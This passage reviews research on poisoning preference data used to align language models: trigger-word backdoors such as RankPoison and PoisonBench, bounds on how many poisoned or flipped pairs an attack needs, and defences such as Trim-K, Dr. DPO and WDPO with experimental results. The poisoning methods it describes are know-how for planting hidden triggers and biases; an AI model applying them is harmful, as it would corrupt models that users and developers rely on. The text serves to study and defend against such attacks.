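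Two early studies from 2024, summarised in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), showed that such attacks could work on language models. In RankPoison, a malicious labeller flipped preferences so that the model wrote much longer answers when a prompt began with a trigger word. PoisonBench tested many models against attacks that inserted a brand or a politician's name into answers, or that made a model less helpful when a trigger was present. Models often reacted to variations of the trigger that were not in the training data.

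PoisonBench found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect of the attack. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 1% to 2% adds as much as going from 5% to 10%, so each added poisoned pair has less effect than the one before.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new pairs to a dataset to make the model behave in a chosen way. The attacker knows the existing data and the training method, and can write two answers that differ in any way the attack requires. The analysis covers log-linear models for DPO, and for RLHF it also assumes a reward model that is a weighted sum of features.

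Their upper bounds grow in proportion to the amount of clean data, which suggests that the share of poisoned pairs matters more than their number. But an upper bound only shows how many pairs are enough, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer. The bounds are therefore compatible with Hillel and colleagues' experiments with malicious ratings, in which the number mattered more than the share.

The lower bound for DPO is much less informative. Let *D* be the distance between the weights of the reference model and those the attacker wants, λ the strength of a penalty that keeps the model near the reference, and *n* the number of clean pairs. If the attacker has to hit the target almost exactly, the number of poisoned pairs is at least about

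λ*D*² / 0.28 − *n*

With λ = 1 and *D* = 20, the first term is about 1,440. If there are 1,000 clean pairs, the attacker needs at least 440 poisoned ones. With 2,000 clean pairs, the bound is negative, so it does not rule out any attack. This proof therefore cannot show that large datasets are safe, though they are not necessarily easy to poison.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO is harder to poison than RLHF when the attacker's target is far from the reference, because DPO tends to stay closer to the reference. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is also informative only for small datasets or distant targets.

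An attacker who can only flip existing labels has less freedom. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse this case for log-linear DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They assume the attacker knows the whole dataset and has chosen a target model. For training to settle at the target's weights, the flips must cancel *g*, the gradient of the clean loss at those weights. One flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖*g*‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and ‖*g*‖ = 100, the minimum is 500 flips.

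Whether so few are enough depends on how the pairs differ. Yang and colleagues prove that *K* flips cannot cancel *g* exactly if

‖*g*‖² > *B*² (*K* + μ*K*(*K* − 1))

*B* is the size of the largest change a single flip can make to the gradient. μ measures how closely the two most similar changes line up, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions. With *B* = 1, a hundred flips can cancel a gradient of length at most 10 if μ is 0, 46 if μ is 0.2, and 100 if μ is 1. An attack is therefore easier when many pairs differ in the same way, for example because one answer is longer.

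Yang and colleagues ran small experiments on subsets of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which comes from Reddit. They flipped 7 of 50 labels in one test and 10 of 401 in another, then checked whether an attacker could find flips that reproduced the resulting model. In the 50-pair test, the attack found all seven. The attacked model was 0.224 away from the clean model and about 0.012 away from the target model, measured by the difference in the probabilities they assigned to answers.

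The researchers created these targets by flipping labels, so each target was guaranteed to be reachable. The test shows that an attacker can find the right flips when they exist, but not that a few flips can produce any behaviour the attacker wants.

### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

In October 2026, the same researchers proposed a defence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do not try to identify flipped labels. Instead, they calculate how much damage a flip could do on each pair and remove the pairs with the greatest potential. The score of pair *i* is

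*s*ᵢ = β‖*v*ᵢ‖

Flipping a label reverses *v*ᵢ but does not change its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot alter the ranking.

The developer chooses a number *K* that should be at least as large as the number of flips. Trim-K removes the *K* pairs with the highest scores and applies ordinary DPO to the other *N* − *K*:

F(θ) = (1/(*N* − *K*)) Σ Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the sum covers the pairs that remain.

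Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the influence of the top *K*. The pair ranked *r* in the top *K* gets the weight exp(−(*K* + 1 − *r*)/τ), and pairs outside it get 1. With *K* = 3 and τ = 2, the top three pairs have weights of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.61. A very small τ gives almost the same result as Trim-K, and a very large τ is close to ordinary DPO. Both Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K can include a regulariser, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which penalises distance from the reference weights θ₀.

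The guarantee compares the gradient of Trim-K on attacked data with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset. For any choice of up to *K* flips, the two differ by at most

*C* + *K*δ/(*N* − *K*)

*C* is the error caused by discarding clean pairs, and δ is the highest score among the remaining ones. The distance between the final weights and those of clean DPO is at most the sum divided by a measure of how sharply the loss curves. The proof requires a log-linear model whose weights stay bounded during training.

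Yang and colleagues also show that *C* is at most (*K*δ + *S*)/*N*, where *S* is the total score of the removed pairs. In an invented dataset of ten pairs, two have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, and the rest have 0.5. Without a defence, two flips can shift the gradient by at most *S*/*N* = 0.38. Trim-K with *K* = 2 reduces the attacker's part to 2 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.125, but the limit on *C* is 0.48, so the combined limit is about 0.61.

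This total is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO, because *S*/*N* is one of its terms. *C* may be much smaller in practice if the discarded pairs contain the same information as the others, but a developer would need clean labels to calculate it. The argument for using the defence therefore depends on experiments.

### How well trimming worked

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from SHP. A small, frozen language model turned each answer into 384 numbers, and DPO trained only the weights used to add them into a score, so the researchers did not fine-tune a language model. They flipped 48,000 labels (30%), which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

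The researchers chose which pairs to flip at random, by highest score, or with their own earlier attack. That attack aimed for weights on the opposite side of the reference from those of clean DPO. For each prompt, they compared a model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers with those from clean DPO. The table shows the average difference (Kullback-Leibler divergence), where zero means identical.

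| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with regulariser | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with regulariser | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with regulariser | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
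| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Chowdhury and colleagues' correction was by far the best method against random flips, but it was by far the worst in the table against the targeted attack, which did nearly four times as much harm with the correction as with no defence. The correction used the true flip rate of 30%, so the pattern of the flips caused the failure, not a bad estimate of *e*.

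Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, because it then removed every flipped label. It did worse than ordinary DPO against the targeted attack. The 48,000 pairs it discarded there included only 42% of the flipped pairs and nearly 28,000 unflipped ones.

Adding the regulariser made Trim-K better than ordinary DPO in this test, but most of the improvement came from the regulariser. The regulariser alone reduced the difference from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it further to 0.118. Yang and colleagues checked whether the choice of pairs mattered by removing the same number at random. Random removal gave worse results under both chosen attacks but slightly better ones with random flips or clean data.

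The distances between the weights are less encouraging. The attacker's target was 40.3 from the clean solution, and the reference was halfway between them, about 20.2 from each. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K with the regulariser ended 21.2 from the clean solution, so by this measure the developer would have done slightly better by not training on the labels at all. Yang and colleagues rely more on the models' probabilities than on this distance, and they note that neither directly measures the quality of the answers.

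### The cost when the labels are clean

The zeros in the first column apply only if the developer knows there has been no attack and sets *K* to zero. With clean labels and *K* still at 48,000, Trim-K differed from clean DPO by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007. The regulariser caused a larger difference of 0.069 even with *K* at zero, which is more than randomly flipping 30% of the labels caused in ordinary DPO.

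When an attack flips few labels, regularised defences can leave the model further from the clean model than ordinary DPO does. Yang and colleagues also tested 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets: SHP; a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue; and UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI system. When the targeted attack flipped 5% of the labels, ordinary DPO differed from the clean model by 0.010 to 0.015, and the regularised defences by 0.023 to 0.039. At 20% and 30%, the regularised defences did better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets.

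Choosing *K* is also hard. The researchers chose it by comparing models with one trained on clean labels, which a developer under attack would not have. Even with that help, fewer than half of the chosen values met the guarantee's requirement that *K* be at least the true number of flips.

In a further test with a neural network of eight hidden units, the scores no longer stayed constant during training. Under a 30% attack, Trim-K without the regulariser again did worse than ordinary DPO (0.297 against 0.213), but with the regulariser it did better (0.115). Recalculating the scores every 500 steps improved that to 0.106. A network this small is weak evidence of how the method would work in a language model with billions of weights.

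### Filtering suspicious pairs

Another approach, used by Dr. DPO, is to reduce a label's weight gradually as the probability the model gives it falls. With the setting that Yang and colleagues used, the weight is proportional to that probability, σ(*z*). If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, a flipped label has a quarter of the weight of a correct one. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, ordinary DPO stops raising the probability of the correct answer at 80%, but Dr. DPO would continue to raise it.

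This also suppresses honest minorities. If 70% of labellers prefer A, ordinary DPO settles at 70% confidence in A. By the same calculation, Dr. DPO with this setting updates towards A at every level of confidence, so the model keeps moving towards certainty. The 30% who prefer B lose their influence, just as careless labellers do.

Like the filters against trolls, this one can discount honest labels if the model has learned from enough false ones. In the SHP experiment, Dr. DPO matched ordinary DPO on clean labels but did worse under all three kinds of flips, by 0.082, 0.423 and 1.066. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a flipped label keeps some influence on Dr. DPO no matter how highly the model rates the wrongly rejected answer.

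WDPO was the most resistant to the targeted attack, though it was designed to prepare a model for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. It limits how strongly the model reacts to small changes in the answers' features. WDPO scored 0.103 under the attack, better than any version of Trim-K, but it scored 0.096 on clean labels, so it was about equally far from the clean solution with or without the attack.

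### Paying for honest labels

Developers could also try to prevent bad labels by paying labellers a bonus for agreeing with each other. Suppose a labeller earns one unit whenever a second person gives the same label. On a pair where 95% of people prefer the same answer, someone who reads both answers and agrees with the majority earns 0.95 units on average, and someone who clicks at random earns 0.5. The bonus makes care worthwhile if the extra 0.45 units is worth more to the labeller than the effort of reading the answers.

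The same bonus encourages lying when opinions differ. A labeller who prefers B but expects 70% of others to prefer A earns 0.3 units on average by answering honestly and 0.7 by choosing A. If many people respond to this incentive, the labels reflect what labellers expect others to say, and the dataset overstates how many people hold the majority view. Two workers who copy their answers from the same chatbot would also collect the bonus on nearly every pair.

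A bonus has little effect on an attacker who needs only a few labels. Someone who answers 1,000 clear-cut pairs and lies on ten of them loses an expected 0.9 units per lie, or 9 out of 950. Anyone motivated enough to plan such an attack is unlikely to be put off by losing 1% of the pay.
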